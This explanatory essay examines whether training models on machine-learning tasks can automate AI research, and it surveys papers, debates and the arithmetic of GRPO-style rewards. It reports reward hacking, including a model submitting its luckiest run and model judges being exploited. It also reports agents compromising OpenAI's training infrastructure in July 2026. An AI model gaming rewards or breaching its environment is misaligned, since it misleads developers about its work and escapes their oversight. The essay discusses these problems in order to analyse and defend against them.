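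However, R1's gains did not spread to everything a researcher does. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports that, with 16 hours per task, R1 did about as well as a 28th-percentile human expert on six AI research tasks. METR was surprised that DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's pretraining but not its practice in reasoning, did equally well. This may be because R1 had practised answering set questions but had done little work with tools over many hours. OpenAI's o1, another model trained to reason at length, scored much higher, so practice in reasoning can sometimes help. But in R1's case, a modest amount of practice greatly improved the practised skill and left research engineering about where it was.

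### Rebuilding existing software

To remedy the shortage, Mechanize proposes training models to rebuild existing software, which it calls replication training. Each task has a specification and a reference implementation, a working program that meets the specification. Barnett and colleagues would start with simple command-line tools that carry out obscure encryption methods. The model reads the specification and writes its own version of the tool. The grader can then run both programs on the same files and check that the outputs are identical. The approach could extend to websites, professional software and games.

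The supply of practice tasks would be enormous, because the internet is full of software and nobody has to invent them. Barnett and colleagues cite estimates that Windows Server 2008 and the video game Grand Theft Auto V each took on the order of 10,000 years of human effort, which they think is about as much as a large training run would need.

They also expect this practice to help where current models are weak. To rebuild a 10,000-line encryption tool, a model has to follow long instructions exactly and notice its earlier mistakes. Code that only looks right isn't enough, because one wrong step changes the output.

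Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that the tests are hard to write and that engineers seldom need an exact copy of a program. They also don't expect replication training to automate all work. A model might learn to complete very complex software projects from a precise design but remain poor at management or at planning outside software.

For AI research, the nearest equivalent is reproducing a published paper. The paper is the specification and its results are the reference, although the grader has to accept a range of results because a trained network's accuracy varies from run to run. This would be good practice for building and running experiments, but not for deciding what is worth trying or how to tell whether it worked, because the original researchers already made those decisions.

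### Choosing the question and the score

Whoever set the leaf exercise decided that recognising diseases from photographs was worthwhile and that success meant the share of correct labels. A researcher might disagree with both decisions. If 95% of the leaves on a real farm are healthy, a program that calls every leaf healthy will be right 95% of the time but useless to the farmer. A missed case of blight may destroy the crop, while a false alarm leads to one unnecessary spraying, so a better score would penalise missed cases more heavily. The researcher might also notice that all 10,000 photographs came from a single farm and decide that the project needs new photographs more than a new model.

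Practice on the exercise doesn't reward such thinking and may discourage it. Suppose the model had spent the two hours of the 0.71 attempt showing that the score was misleading, and had submitted no program. That attempt would have scored 0. The average of the four attempts would have fallen to 0.59, so the attempt's weight would have been −0.59. Training would then have made the model much less likely to question the exercise, however good its objection was.

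Erdil and colleagues describe the same difficulty in software engineering. An automatic grader can easily check whether new code passes existing tests. It is far harder to grade how well an agent serves a customer who has no full specification in mind, or whether the agent avoids early decisions that will be hard to reverse. They argue that until graders can do this, nobody can know whether an AI can work as a fully independent engineer.

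One possible solution is to let another model judge the work, but the model being trained can learn to raise its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. This is called reward hacking, and DeepSeek avoided model judges for mathematics, code and logic because they are prone to it during long training. *DeepSeek-R1* describes using fixed rules for those subjects instead, such as comparing the final answer with a known one. DeepSeek did use a model judge for helpfulness, built from 66,000 pairs of better and worse answers, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, after finding that more steps could lead to reward hacking. A judge of research questions would probably be harder to build, because it can take years to learn whether a question was worth asking.

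A model that is pretrained before it practices on existing tasks relies less on those tasks to learn which problems matter, because pretraining text includes reviews and arguments about that question. Scored tasks also require many smaller decisions. In a contest to train a network faster, a model has to decide which idea to test next, whether a surprising result is a bug, and when to give up on an approach. Nobody scores these decisions separately, but good ones tend to raise the final score, so reinforcement learning can still improve them.

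A contest's final score can't reward a decision to leave the contest and work on something else. A company could design tasks that reward this, for instance by offering several projects and grading the choice between them by how much each one later achieved. But the company would have to run all the projects, which is expensive, and it would be building a new kind of task because the existing ones were not enough.

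### How broad is a researcher's job?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that research requires a much wider range of abilities than most people assume. Their Epoch AI essay, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, is mainly about the sources of AI's economic gains, but it also challenges the idea that AI will automate science first and everything else afterwards. That order would make sense if scientists mostly did abstract reasoning, by which they mean purely linguistic, logical or mathematical work, including coding and writing reports.

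To test this, Erdil and Barnett took the 14 tasks that the O\*NET database lists for medical scientists and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for 6, including writing journal articles and applying for grants. Only one of these 6 was among the five most important tasks. The other 8 include preparing tissue samples, handling toxic materials safely, and planning and directing studies. They found a similar pattern when they had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into those that need only abstract reasoning, those that need complex work on a computer and those that need a person to be present.

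They infer that to take over research entirely, an AI would have to operate ordinary software, coordinate with people, keep complex projects on course for a long time and handle physical equipment. Many routine jobs demand less, so they expect AI to automate a large share of ordinary work, across many industries, before it can fully take over research.

The count is rough. Erdil and Barnett call their answers guesses, and some are debatable. For instance, planning a study might seem to be mostly reasoning. They don't explain each answer, but they say the most critical parts of the job also require coordinating with others and keeping track of a lot of information. The count also doesn't account for how much time each task takes.

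This breakdown of 14 tasks is an even weaker guide to AI research. At least three of the eight tasks that need more than reasoning are hands-on laboratory work: handling toxic materials, preparing samples and using instruments such as electron microscopes. AI researchers work at a computer and can start an experiment by typing a command. Without those three tasks, abstract reasoning is enough for 6 of the remaining 11, or slightly more than half. Technicians could keep installing and repairing the chips while AI did the research.

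The rest of the argument applies to AI research better than the laboratory examples suggest. AI researchers also have to plan and direct studies, for example by deciding which experiments get computing power, and a large training run involves many people over many months. A model that could manage this work could probably do much other office work too. Erdil and colleagues make the same argument about software engineering, which they think may be one of the first office jobs AI takes on and one of the last it fully automates.

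A test from November 2026 supports the claim that models can score highly and still have gaps in these broader abilities. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes giving six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, even though these two models lead its general index of AI capabilities.

Even if the jobs need the same abilities, AI may not automate them in the order Erdil and Barnett expect, because mistakes do more harm in some jobs than in others. An AI that has one excellent idea in fifty may be valuable in research, where the company can test all fifty and keep the one that works, but an AI that got the accounts right one time in fifty would be useless. A system with uneven abilities could therefore take over much of AI research while remaining too unreliable for jobs that look easier.

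Even if AI research requires broad abilities, that also doesn't settle how a company should train for them. It could start with machine-learning tasks, see where the resulting model fails in real projects, and build environments for working with colleagues or managing a month-long experiment. If each new environment improved only the ability it was built for, the company would have to train separately for each ability the job requires, and Erdil and Barnett's argument suggests that there are a great many.

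## Why might direct training on AI research tasks be enough?

AI research requires many abilities, but a single score, such as the final time in a training-speed contest, might train many of them together. Supporters of direct training think AI research has unusually many such scores, so a pretrained model could learn most of the job by practising it. Others add that AI can speed up research a great deal without learning the whole job.

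### Research that ends in a number

Much of AI research aims to improve a number, such as prediction error, training time or the cost of an answer. In a November 2026 video for investors, which Willison (2026) transcribed, Anthropic measures its discoveries in "compute multipliers". If a model of a certain quality used to take 100 units of computation to train and a new method needs 25, the multiplier is 4. Anthropic says its multipliers stack, so discoveries worth 1.25 and 1.2 together give 1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5. A grader could reward a model for each discovery in proportion to the logarithm of the discovery's multiplier, so that the rewards for separate discoveries would add up to the reward for their combined multiplier.

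Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks this makes AI research easier to train on than mathematics in some ways. In an August 2026 debate with Dwarkesh Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Ryan Greenblatt*), he said that a mathematician often can't tell whether an unfinished proof is nearly there, but someone trying to halve a training time can see when they are halfway. Improvements in machine learning also tend to combine without interfering with each other.

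The NanoGPT contest fits this description well. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that entrants cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold speedup in 82 documented steps, or about 4% per step on average. METR estimated, very roughly, that each 1% improvement took people 16 hours, and two leading contributors said most of their time went into ideas that failed. The contest's records omit those failures, but a model practising in the same environment would get a score for every idea it tried, including the failed ones.

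Current models can already make partial progress on this kind of problem, and some get much further than others. In *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and sells computing power, gave 18 models a version of the contest in which they improve the optimizer to reduce the number of training steps. The starting point was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Fable 5 got to 3,010 within 24 hours and eventually to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap, while the smaller Sonnet 5 closed 27%. Reinforcement learning can use score differences this large as a training signal, although Prime Intellect did not train the models on the results.

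The checks took little compute too. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents made about 10,000 runs using 14,000 chip-hours, or about 1.4 chip-hours a run. One contest can also supply many exercises. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Miller and colleagues, 2025) turned the speedrun's history into 19 tasks. In each, an agent gets the previous record's code and has to reproduce the next improvement.

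### What a model would practise

Greenblatt would start with tasks that fit on about eight chips. The model might train an image classifier, a video generator or a network the size of GPT-2, or it might turn a suggested algorithm into working code. He would then add short fine-tuning runs on much larger models and a few experiments at full scale. When a model doing real research at the company found a good method, engineers could turn that experiment into a new training environment. He presumes companies already do some of this.

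Patel imagined a future GPT-7.5 practising in a hundred such environments. In one, the model has to build a program that gets better every time it plays the same video game, by any method that works. After enough practice, the next model might have excellent intuitions about machine learning. He found the idea easier to believe because of AI's recent success in mathematics, where answers are also easy to check.

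He was less sure that practice would produce new ways of thinking about a problem. His example was scaling laws, the finding that a model's error falls predictably as its size, data and computation grow. It helped companies train GPT-4, but somebody first had to decide which quantities to compare and how to plot them. A reward for lowering NanoGPT's error would take a long time to encourage that kind of work.

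Greenblatt answered that machine learning is a shallow field compared with mathematics. Scaling laws take little time to explain, whereas the deepest ideas in mathematics are hard to understand even after someone has found them. In his view, AI systems mostly lack a feel for the details of experiments. He suggested that reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning could have produced interesting mathematical results even with GPT-3, if researchers had got the details right and scaled it up enough.

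Patel asked why the many researchers working on reasoning in 2022 hadn't managed it. Greenblatt blamed bugs and a shortage of computation, since more computation lets researchers get results from an imperfect method. His explanation is plausible, but it only partly supports his case. Better judgement might have made up for some of the missing computation, but to the extent that human researchers were waiting for chips, automated researchers would have had to wait too.

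Greenblatt said the hardest part of AI research to verify is decisions about large experiments, because a company gets only a few tries at them. He thinks companies can reduce the problem by training smaller models more often and by getting better at predicting large runs from small ones. They can also train models to find the subtle bugs that ruin large runs, by planting a bug in a training program and rewarding the model for pointing it out. For the remaining problem, choosing which large experiments to run, he expects practice on everything else to carry over well enough, but he offered no measurement of this.

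### Do models need more human expertise?

Patel's main doubt was about data. He argued that models became good at coding partly because an industry worth tens of billions of dollars turned experts' judgement into worked examples and training environments. An AI that automates research would have to replace this contribution. He cited a news report that Google was paying nearly $2 billion for Mechanize as a sign of how much this expertise is worth.

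Greenblatt thinks companies would have lost little without the last two doublings of expert data. He said environments have improved since 2024, mainly because engineers know better which ones to build and AI now does much of the building. He guessed that companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on computation as on data. Patel replied that oil is only about 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it. A small share of spending can indeed be essential, but a high price for Mechanize doesn't show that expert data is the main limit.

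They also had to agree on what counts as data. Better data accounted for most of the improvement in the pretraining experiment described earlier, but Greenblatt would credit most of that improvement to research. Paid experts wrote very little of the text. Engineers improved the datasets by learning to filter web pages, which they can study by running experiments, and an AI doing research could do the same.

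Greenblatt proposed a test of his view. One AI system would build a training process with the newest methods but almost no expert data, and another would use 2024 methods with a lot of expert data. He expects the newest methods to do quite well, though he admits the comparison would be messy.

Patel's argument is much weaker for AI research than for the jobs he gave as examples of missing data, which were running a chip factory, persuading Congress and negotiating with Iran. A beginner in those jobs has no quick way to find out what works, but an AI researcher can often run an experiment.

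### Does an AI researcher need the untrainable skills?

Suppose GPT-8 designs GPT-9 and has to find out whether the new model can run a business or negotiate a trade deal. Patel pointed out that nobody can put those tasks into a sealed-off computer and repeat them thousands of times. GPT-8 might keep raising the scores it can measure without making progress on abilities like these.

Greenblatt expects broad practice to carry over to such work, and he would check this by holding some tasks out of training and seeing how models handle unfamiliar jobs over a few days. He also questions whether the missing skills matter, since an AI that is excellent at research on algorithms, chips, factories and robots could transform the world even if it were poor at politics. Patel compares this to arriving in the 18th century with steamships and telegraphs but no idea how to handle Parliament.

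This partly answers the argument that research takes almost every ability. A company can leave courtroom advocacy out of its training collection and still hope to get an AI researcher, but it has to include coordinating a large project and deciding who gets computing power, because these are part of research. Greenblatt's plan also relies on practice in a wide range of environments where a model must learn as it goes, so it is closer to the weighted mix than to training on machine-learning tasks alone.

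### Speeding up researchers without replacing them

Daniel Paleka argues in *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* that AIs could speed up AI research even if they are bad at doing it themselves. He agrees that companies don't yet know how to train a model to come up with good research ideas. But researchers spend much of their time on other work, and he thinks companies can train models to do that work without inventing anything new in machine learning.

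He lists seven such tasks and says there are clear ways to generate labels or rewards for all of them. The second column of the table gives one possible way for each.

| Task on Paleka's list | A possible label or reward |
|---|---|
| Turn instructions into code | The code passes tests written for the researcher's own version |
| Work out what the researcher meant and build that | The researcher keeps the change instead of rewriting it |
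| Learn a researcher's preferences over time | The researcher makes fewer corrections in later sessions |
| Run experiments and fix minor problems | The run finishes and matches a known good result |
| Check code for bugs and suspicious logic | The model finds a bug that engineers planted |
| Spot anomalies in data | The model finds records that engineers corrupted, such as mislabelled leaves |
| Monitor experiments and raise the alarm | On records of old runs, the alarm comes before the known failure and not in healthy runs |

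Some of these signals are weaker than others, since a researcher in a hurry may keep a change that is wrong. Paleka also mentions that researchers do all of this work at a keyboard, so a company can record what its own staff type and train a model to imitate them.

AI can speed up research by helping researchers test ideas faster. Suppose a researcher spends one day choosing an experiment, three days writing and debugging the code, and one day interpreting the result. If AI cuts the three days of coding to half a day, the whole cycle takes 2.5 days instead of five, and the researcher can test twice as many ideas. The same AI might still score zero on a test that asks it to complete the project alone. Because the other two days of work remain, even instant coding would make the researcher only 2.5 times as fast.

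Evidence from Anthropic fits Paleka's argument. METR found in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which the staff used largely as a research assistant. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that even Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

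The size of the effect is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports METR's warning that the index may overstate the real improvement because it covers easily checked tasks. Staff said they were about 12 times as productive with the best internal model, but METR treated these informal answers as very weak evidence. Code volume is also an imperfect measure. In an earlier note, METR (2026) calculated that an eightfold rise in merged code implies that researchers are more than twice as productive, unless much of the new code is wordy or barely useful.

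Paleka's argument therefore looks right about acceleration, but it gives only limited support to the idea that direct training on research tasks is enough. Anthropic's models have broad training, and outsiders can't tell how much of their usefulness comes from practice on research tasks. Under Paleka's argument, people also still do the work that is hardest to train models for. OpenAI expects such work to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottleneck. A person intervened at least once in more than half of its agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours.

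### Models improve where developers aim them

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, said in 2025 that AI researchers solve domains when they focus on them, "not really by accident". In his article *State of play of AI progress*, he explains that companies treat popular benchmarks as training goals. They may pay thousands to millions of dollars for new data that looks practically identical to the test questions, though they don't train on the questions themselves. Scores then rise quickly, which can give the false impression that models are improving at everything.

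This is encouraging for the narrow route, because AI companies are now aiming at AI research. If focus was enough for mathematics and coding, it should at least raise scores on paper replications and speed contests. But developers choose their targets partly by what they expect to work, so they will have tried few of the domains where focus would fail. It is also unclear what kind of focus is needed, since a company can aim at AI research by adding tasks, improving the general model, or both.

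Lambert himself doubts that focus will produce a full AI researcher. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that agents will do well at lowering a single error score, but he thinks the best researchers do something different by making many ideas work together. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance without damaging the model elsewhere. His own work on the Tülu 3 model included one such gain by luck, when a small set of instruction-following examples also improved mathematics, which nobody had been optimising for.

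To make training tasks more like real AI research, a company could score a model on fifty measures at once and penalise a decline in any of them. Someone would still have to decide how large a gain in mathematics would justify making the model's writing worse.

### Late rewards and scores that models can exploit

Paleka acknowledges that good ideas are hard to reward, because the results are sparse and arrive long after the idea. If an agent makes 300 decisions during a six-month project and gets one score at the end, the simple method from the leaf exercise would give them all the same weight. The agent would then become less likely to repeat a clever experiment if the project failed. These errors would average out over thousands of projects, but no company can run thousands of six-month projects for practice.

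A comment under Lambert's 2025 post suggests two ways round this. Companies can reward research insights that improve performance in small, quick experiments, and they can train models to forecast the results of training runs. For forecasts, records of past experiments already contain the answers. If a model gives a probability of 0.8 that an idea will work and it does, its error is −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22. If the idea fails, the error is −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61. The model gets its score at once, and failed experiments are as useful as successful ones. This training would teach a model to judge existing ideas, which is a large part of research taste, but it would help less with coming up with new ones.

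Small experiments can also mislead. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* describes research on algorithms from 2012 to 2023, which found that new algorithms bring larger benefits as models use more computation. An idea that barely helps a tiny network may therefore be very valuable in a large one, but a model trained only on experiments with tiny networks would learn to discard it. Greenblatt's larger fine-tuning runs would help, though each attempt would take more compute.

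Another problem is that a model can raise its score without improving its program. Training times and errors vary a little with a network's random starting point. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.3%, the best of 100 runs of the same program will look about 0.75% better than average, so a model could win a reward by running one program many times and submitting the luckiest result. The grader can prevent this by rerunning the program from new starting points, but its designers also have to anticipate other exploits.

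Reward hacking can do much more harm than inflating a score. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Patel described the attack, which also involved the AI platform Hugging Face, as a kind of reward hacking. Training directly on AI research tasks requires many more environments than people can watch closely, so any estimate of the resources needed for verifiable rewards should include securing those environments.

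### Can an AI learn a skill without examples of it?

Both Patel's doubts about data and the plan to collect research tasks seem to depend on the assumption that a model learns a skill mainly by practising it. Mowshowitz challenged this assumption in a commentary on the debate. He reads Patel as believing that AI needs many well-specified, checkable examples to learn to do something, although it can combine what it has learned into somewhat new things. He then asks which examples taught today's models everything they can do. If they learned from simpler examples and put the pieces together, he asks how simple the pieces can be.

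If models can build complex abilities out of simple ones, they might learn to manage a long research project or judge a new idea without thousands of scored examples of either. That would weaken Patel's case for a data bottleneck. But Patel may hold this view less firmly than Mowshowitz suggests, because he told Greenblatt that how far skills carry over is an empirical question.

The challenge also weakens the case for narrow training. If a model can become good at things it never practised, a company may not need a collection of machine-learning tasks, because broad training could teach the model to do research along with everything else. The case for narrow training depends on skills transferring easily from small experiments to the rest of research, but not so easily from mathematics, coding and office work that the small experiments add little. That is quite possible, since a speed contest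 has more in common with planning a large training run than a geometry problem does. Practice on research tasks could also produce a capable researcher sooner, even if broad training would eventually be enough.

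## How are models trained on machine-learning tasks, and how much do they gain?

Between September 2025 and October 2026, several research groups published results from training models on existing machine-learning tasks on a small scale. Their models are far smaller than those of the leading companies, but their papers report the number of tasks, the training method and the scores, which the companies mostly don't publish. All of these systems start from a broadly pretrained model, so the results show only what training on these tasks adds to pretraining.

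Most of the tasks come from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. OpenAI turned 75 past competitions into a benchmark called MLE-Bench. According to *MLEvolve* (2026), an experienced engineer could solve 22 of them in under two hours each, 38 would take two to ten hours, and 15 would take longer. An agent wins a bronze, silver or gold medal if its final score would have ranked high enough among the human competitors. Researchers often test only on the 22 easiest competitions, known as MLE-Bench Lite, so one extra medal raises the medal rate by 4.5 percentage points.

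Medals are a coarse measure because a model can improve a great deal on hard tasks without changing its medal rate. In the *MLE-World* (2026) experiments, 12 of 17 tasks never produced a gold medal, and one task with a small leaderboard produced more than half of the golds.

### One round of practice

Reinforcement learning on a Kaggle-style task goes through five steps:

1. The environment supplies a task description, labelled data and tools, and keeps the test labels hidden.
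2. The model inspects the data and writes or edits a program that trains a network.
3. The environment runs the program and returns its output, such as an error message or the accuracy on some practice data. The model can then edit the program and run it again until it runs out of time or steps.
4. The grader compares the final predictions with the hidden labels and computes a score.
5. After several separate attempts at the same task, training adjusts the model's parameters in favour of the attempts that scored best.

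In the leaf exercise, each attempt's weight was its score minus the group's average. A widely used method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) also divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how far apart the scores are. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, give the weight of attempt *i*, called its advantage, as

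*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *μ*) / *σ*

where *r*ᵢ is the attempt's score, *μ* is the group's mean and *σ* is its standard deviation.

Suppose four attempts score 0.70, 0.74, 0.74 and 0.82. The mean is 0.75, so the differences from it are −0.05, −0.01, −0.01 and +0.07. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared difference:

*σ* = √((0.0025 + 0.0001 + 0.0001 + 0.0049) / 4) ≈ 0.0436

Dividing each difference by 0.0436 gives advantages of about −1.15, −0.23, −0.23 and 1.61. If the scores had been ten times closer together, at 0.745, 0.749, 0.749 and 0.757, the advantages would have been the same. The division puts tasks with very different units on one scale, but it also lets differences that are only luck strongly affect training.

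GRPO limits how much a single update can change the model. Let *ρ* be the attempt's probability under the updated model divided by its probability before the update. The attempt contributes the smaller of *ρA* and the same product with *ρ* held between 1 − *ε* and 1 + *ε*. If *ε* is 0.2, the best attempt in the example contributes at most 1.2 × 1.61 ≈ 1.93, so making it more than 20% more likely in one update adds nothing further. A separate penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself.

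### What the score does not reward

The formula compares attempts at the same task with each other and doesn't measure the task's value, so it doesn't reward choosing a better question.

Even when someone else chooses the question, the method favours ideas that score well on average, whereas a researcher often wants the best of many ideas. Suppose a safe idea always scores 0.74, while a bold one scores 0.90 one time in ten and otherwise crashes and scores 0. The bold idea averages only 0.09, so training soon makes the model less likely to propose it. But a researcher who tried ten such ideas and kept the best would have a 65% chance of reaching 0.90.

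Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) saw a very similar result in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. They gave Alibaba's Qwen3-30B model the code from an early stage of the NanoGPT contest and asked it for improvements. An automated system turned each idea into code and ran it. The reward was 1 divided by the trained network's error, or 0 if the code failed. Over 68 rounds of reinforcement learning, the average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best idea in each round did not improve.

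During training, the model increasingly proposed one of two simple changes: swapping one way of rescaling the network's internal signals for another, or averaging the network's parameters over recent training steps. These made up 51 of its 128 ideas at the start and 119 of 128 by the end. Its written reasoning also became much shorter. Si and colleagues think this happened because longer reasoning led to more complex ideas, which failed more often. They tried penalising similar ideas, but saw no clear benefit in the first rounds and stopped.

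Si and colleagues got much better results from larger general models without further training. In each round, they showed a model the results of earlier ideas and asked it for both variations and new ideas. Claude Opus 4.5 cut the time to train the network from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, although the human record was 2.1 minutes. The second problem was to improve GRPO as a way of teaching mathematics to a small model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the small model's accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, partly by removing the limit on updates and just subtracting the group's average reward from each reward. The best result from students on a Stanford course was slightly lower, at 68.8%. These results don't isolate the effect of training, because they applied reinforcement learning only to the much weaker Qwen model.

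### The cost of slow feedback

A grader can usually test ordinary software in seconds. In machine learning, each run of the program may have to train a network first. Zhou and colleagues measured an average of 196 seconds per run on the Kaggle competitions they started from. If a model makes four attempts at a task and runs its code 20 times in each, the total is

4 × 20 × 196 seconds ≈ 4.4 hours

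for one update on one task. A company can run the attempts side by side, but it then needs more chips. Si and colleagues used up to 1,024 at once, because each of the 128 ideas needed eight.

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* that slow runs can also distort what the model learns. Many training systems update the model with whatever results have arrived, rather than wait for the rest. If the model is equally likely to write a one-minute program and a ten-minute program, the system receives ten times as many results from the quick program in a given period, so that program has ten times as much influence. In one text-classification competition, the model converged on a simple linear method that ran in under a second, even though slower programs scored higher.

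Yang and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each update by the time the program took. The ten-minute program produces a tenth as many updates, but each now counts ten times as much. With this change, the model found slower but better methods, although its programs still tended to get quicker during training.

They also gave partial credit, because otherwise a program that failed at the last step would have scored no better than one that couldn't load the data. A program that failed started at −10 and gained 0.1 for each stage it reached, such as loading the data or building the network. A separate copy of the model, which stayed fixed during training, added lines to the program to report these stages. If the model being trained had written those lines, it could have learned to print "loaded data" without loading any.

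Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 Kaggle competitions for one to three days. On average, it did 22% better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger general model that worked on each competition for 24 hours with its parameters unchanged. Yang and colleagues report that the small model beat the larger models on eight competitions, but by their published scores it beat all three of the main larger models on seven.

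But Yang and colleagues tested each model on the same competition it had trained on. The training reward was the score on the hidden test data, and the final result was the best score that any of 128 programs got on that data. The small model therefore received feedback on its test answers thousands of times, while Claude had to rely on its own checks. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can find a strong solution to a known problem, but it doesn't show that the model became a better machine-learning engineer. Yang and colleagues leave generalisation to new tasks for future work.

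### Making the datasets smaller

Zhou and colleagues at Meta found that most of the delay came from the size of the datasets. The 60 competitions they started from averaged about 4 million examples each. If they had discarded most of the data, the human leaderboard scores would no longer have applied, so they had language models invent new tasks with only 50 to 200 training examples.

To make a task, one model moves the structure of a real competition to a different setting, for instance from classifying animal photographs to judging road damage. It also creates a hidden rule that produces the correct answers. In the road task, the rule might base damage severity on the proportion of the image made up of edges, with blur added to make this harder to measure. A second model writes the program that generates the images and labels, then trains some simple solutions to set the medal thresholds.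 Other models write the grader and the task description. An automatic check discards the task if the thresholds are in the wrong order or a dummy answer beats the top threshold.

This produced 848 practice tasks and cut the average run from 196 seconds to 14. The 4.4 hours in the earlier example would become 19 minutes. The reward also rises in steps, with 0.1 for using the required format, 0.3 for a valid submission, and a further 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 for reaching the median, bronze, silver and gold thresholds. An attempt that just reaches bronze therefore gets 0.7, which gives the model much more information than a score based only on whether it won a medal.

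Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes and tested them on the 22 competitions in MLE-Bench Lite, none of which they had used as a starting point. The medal rate rose from 13.6% to 22.7% for the 8-billion-parameter model, from 18.2% to 22.7% for the 14-billion model and from 13.6% to 27.3% for the 30-billion model. These relative gains of 25% to 100% come from only two, one and three extra medals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 31.8%, one medal more than the best of these models.

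The gains also depended on the harness. With the AIDE harness, the 30-billion-parameter model won three medals both before and after training. On MLE-Dojo, a second benchmark of 62 Kaggle competitions, the model's score against human competitors rose from 29.1 to 38.6 in one harness but only from 26.0 to 28.7 in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 54.1 in the first of these two harnesses.

When Zhou and colleagues instead fine-tuned the 30-billion-parameter model to imitate Claude's recorded work on the 60 original competitions, its rate of valid submissions on MLE-Dojo fell from 71% to 18% in the first harness, whereas reinforcement learning raised it to 84%. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the model skills that were less tied to one way of working than those it learned by imitation.

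However, a model trained only on tiny datasets always gets its results in seconds, so its training doesn't teach it to judge when a ten-hour run is worthwhile or to notice when one is going wrong.

### Scoring each experiment

*MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain on unseen competitions. It keeps real competitions with full-sized datasets and changes when the model receives its reward. The starting model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token.

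Their software converted past Kaggle competitions into practice tasks by collecting the data, setting some labelled examples aside as a hidden test and writing a grader. It produced 160 tasks, six of which human reviewers rejected. Du and colleagues added 134 tasks from MLE-Dojo and removed every competition that appears in MLE-Bench. They also made scientific tasks from 164 papers in the *Nature* family of journals.

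Training had three stages. The model first learned to imitate recordings of general coding and tool use. It then learned to imitate 636 recordings of two larger general models, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max, attempting machine-learning and scientific tasks. If an attempt got worse after its best submission, Du and colleagues cut off most of what followed, so that the model wouldn't learn to spoil a good solution.

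The last stage of training was reinforcement learning. Whenever the model finished an experiment, all its decisions since the previous experiment received a reward. A crash caused by the model scored −1, a valid submission without a medal −0.4, a bronze or silver medal 1, and a gold medal 2. A valid submission gained 0.2 if it beat the previous one and lost 0.2 if it was worse. Training used these rewards directly as weights, so it didn't have to wait for a group of attempts to finish. The training hardware spent 39% of its time waiting for data, compared with 88% with GRPO.

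The table shows the medal rate on MLE-Bench Lite after each stage, averaged over three evaluations.

| Stage | Medal rate | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.9% | |
| Imitating general coding and tool use | 47.0% | 9.1 |
| Imitating machine-learning and scientific work | 62.1% | 15.2 |
| Reinforcement learning after each experiment | 72.7% | 10.6 |

About a quarter of the improvement came before the model had practised any machine-learning tasks. In the last stage, the new method produced a gain that ordinary GRPO did not. GRPO started from the same 62.1% and ended at 56.1%, though that drop is only about one standard error and may be chance.

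One of the unseen competitions was to recognise birds from recordings. The trained model began with hand-designed audio features, then switched to networks already trained on sound and kept adjusting them. Its score rose from 0.58 to 0.964, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The version without reinforcement learning started at 0.60 and reached only 0.88. Much of what the model learned from reinforcement learning seems to have been how to keep improving a first solution.

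Some of the improvement carried over to less similar work. On 12 tasks that involved improving one part of an algorithm, such as how a network learns to control a robot, the average score rose from 0.32 to 0.43, but four tasks accounted for 87% of the gain. The trained model also wrote a program that used a fixed, weaker language model to solve competition mathematics. The program's accuracy was 43.7% on problems from years the trained model had not used, compared with 23.3% for a program by the starting model. The trained model beat the published result by more than 10% on five of ten scientific tasks, while the starting model did so on none, but Du and colleagues had included similar tasks in the training.

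These gains took a few hundred tasks, far fewer than the five million that seemed necessary by Mechanize's estimation method. But every test still supplied the question and the score.

### Manufacturing tasks from a list of topics

Past competitions will eventually run out. *AI Scientist via Synthetic Task Scaling* (Cai and Behl, 2026) describes a process, named ML-AutoResearch in a later version of the paper, that makes new tasks without human input.

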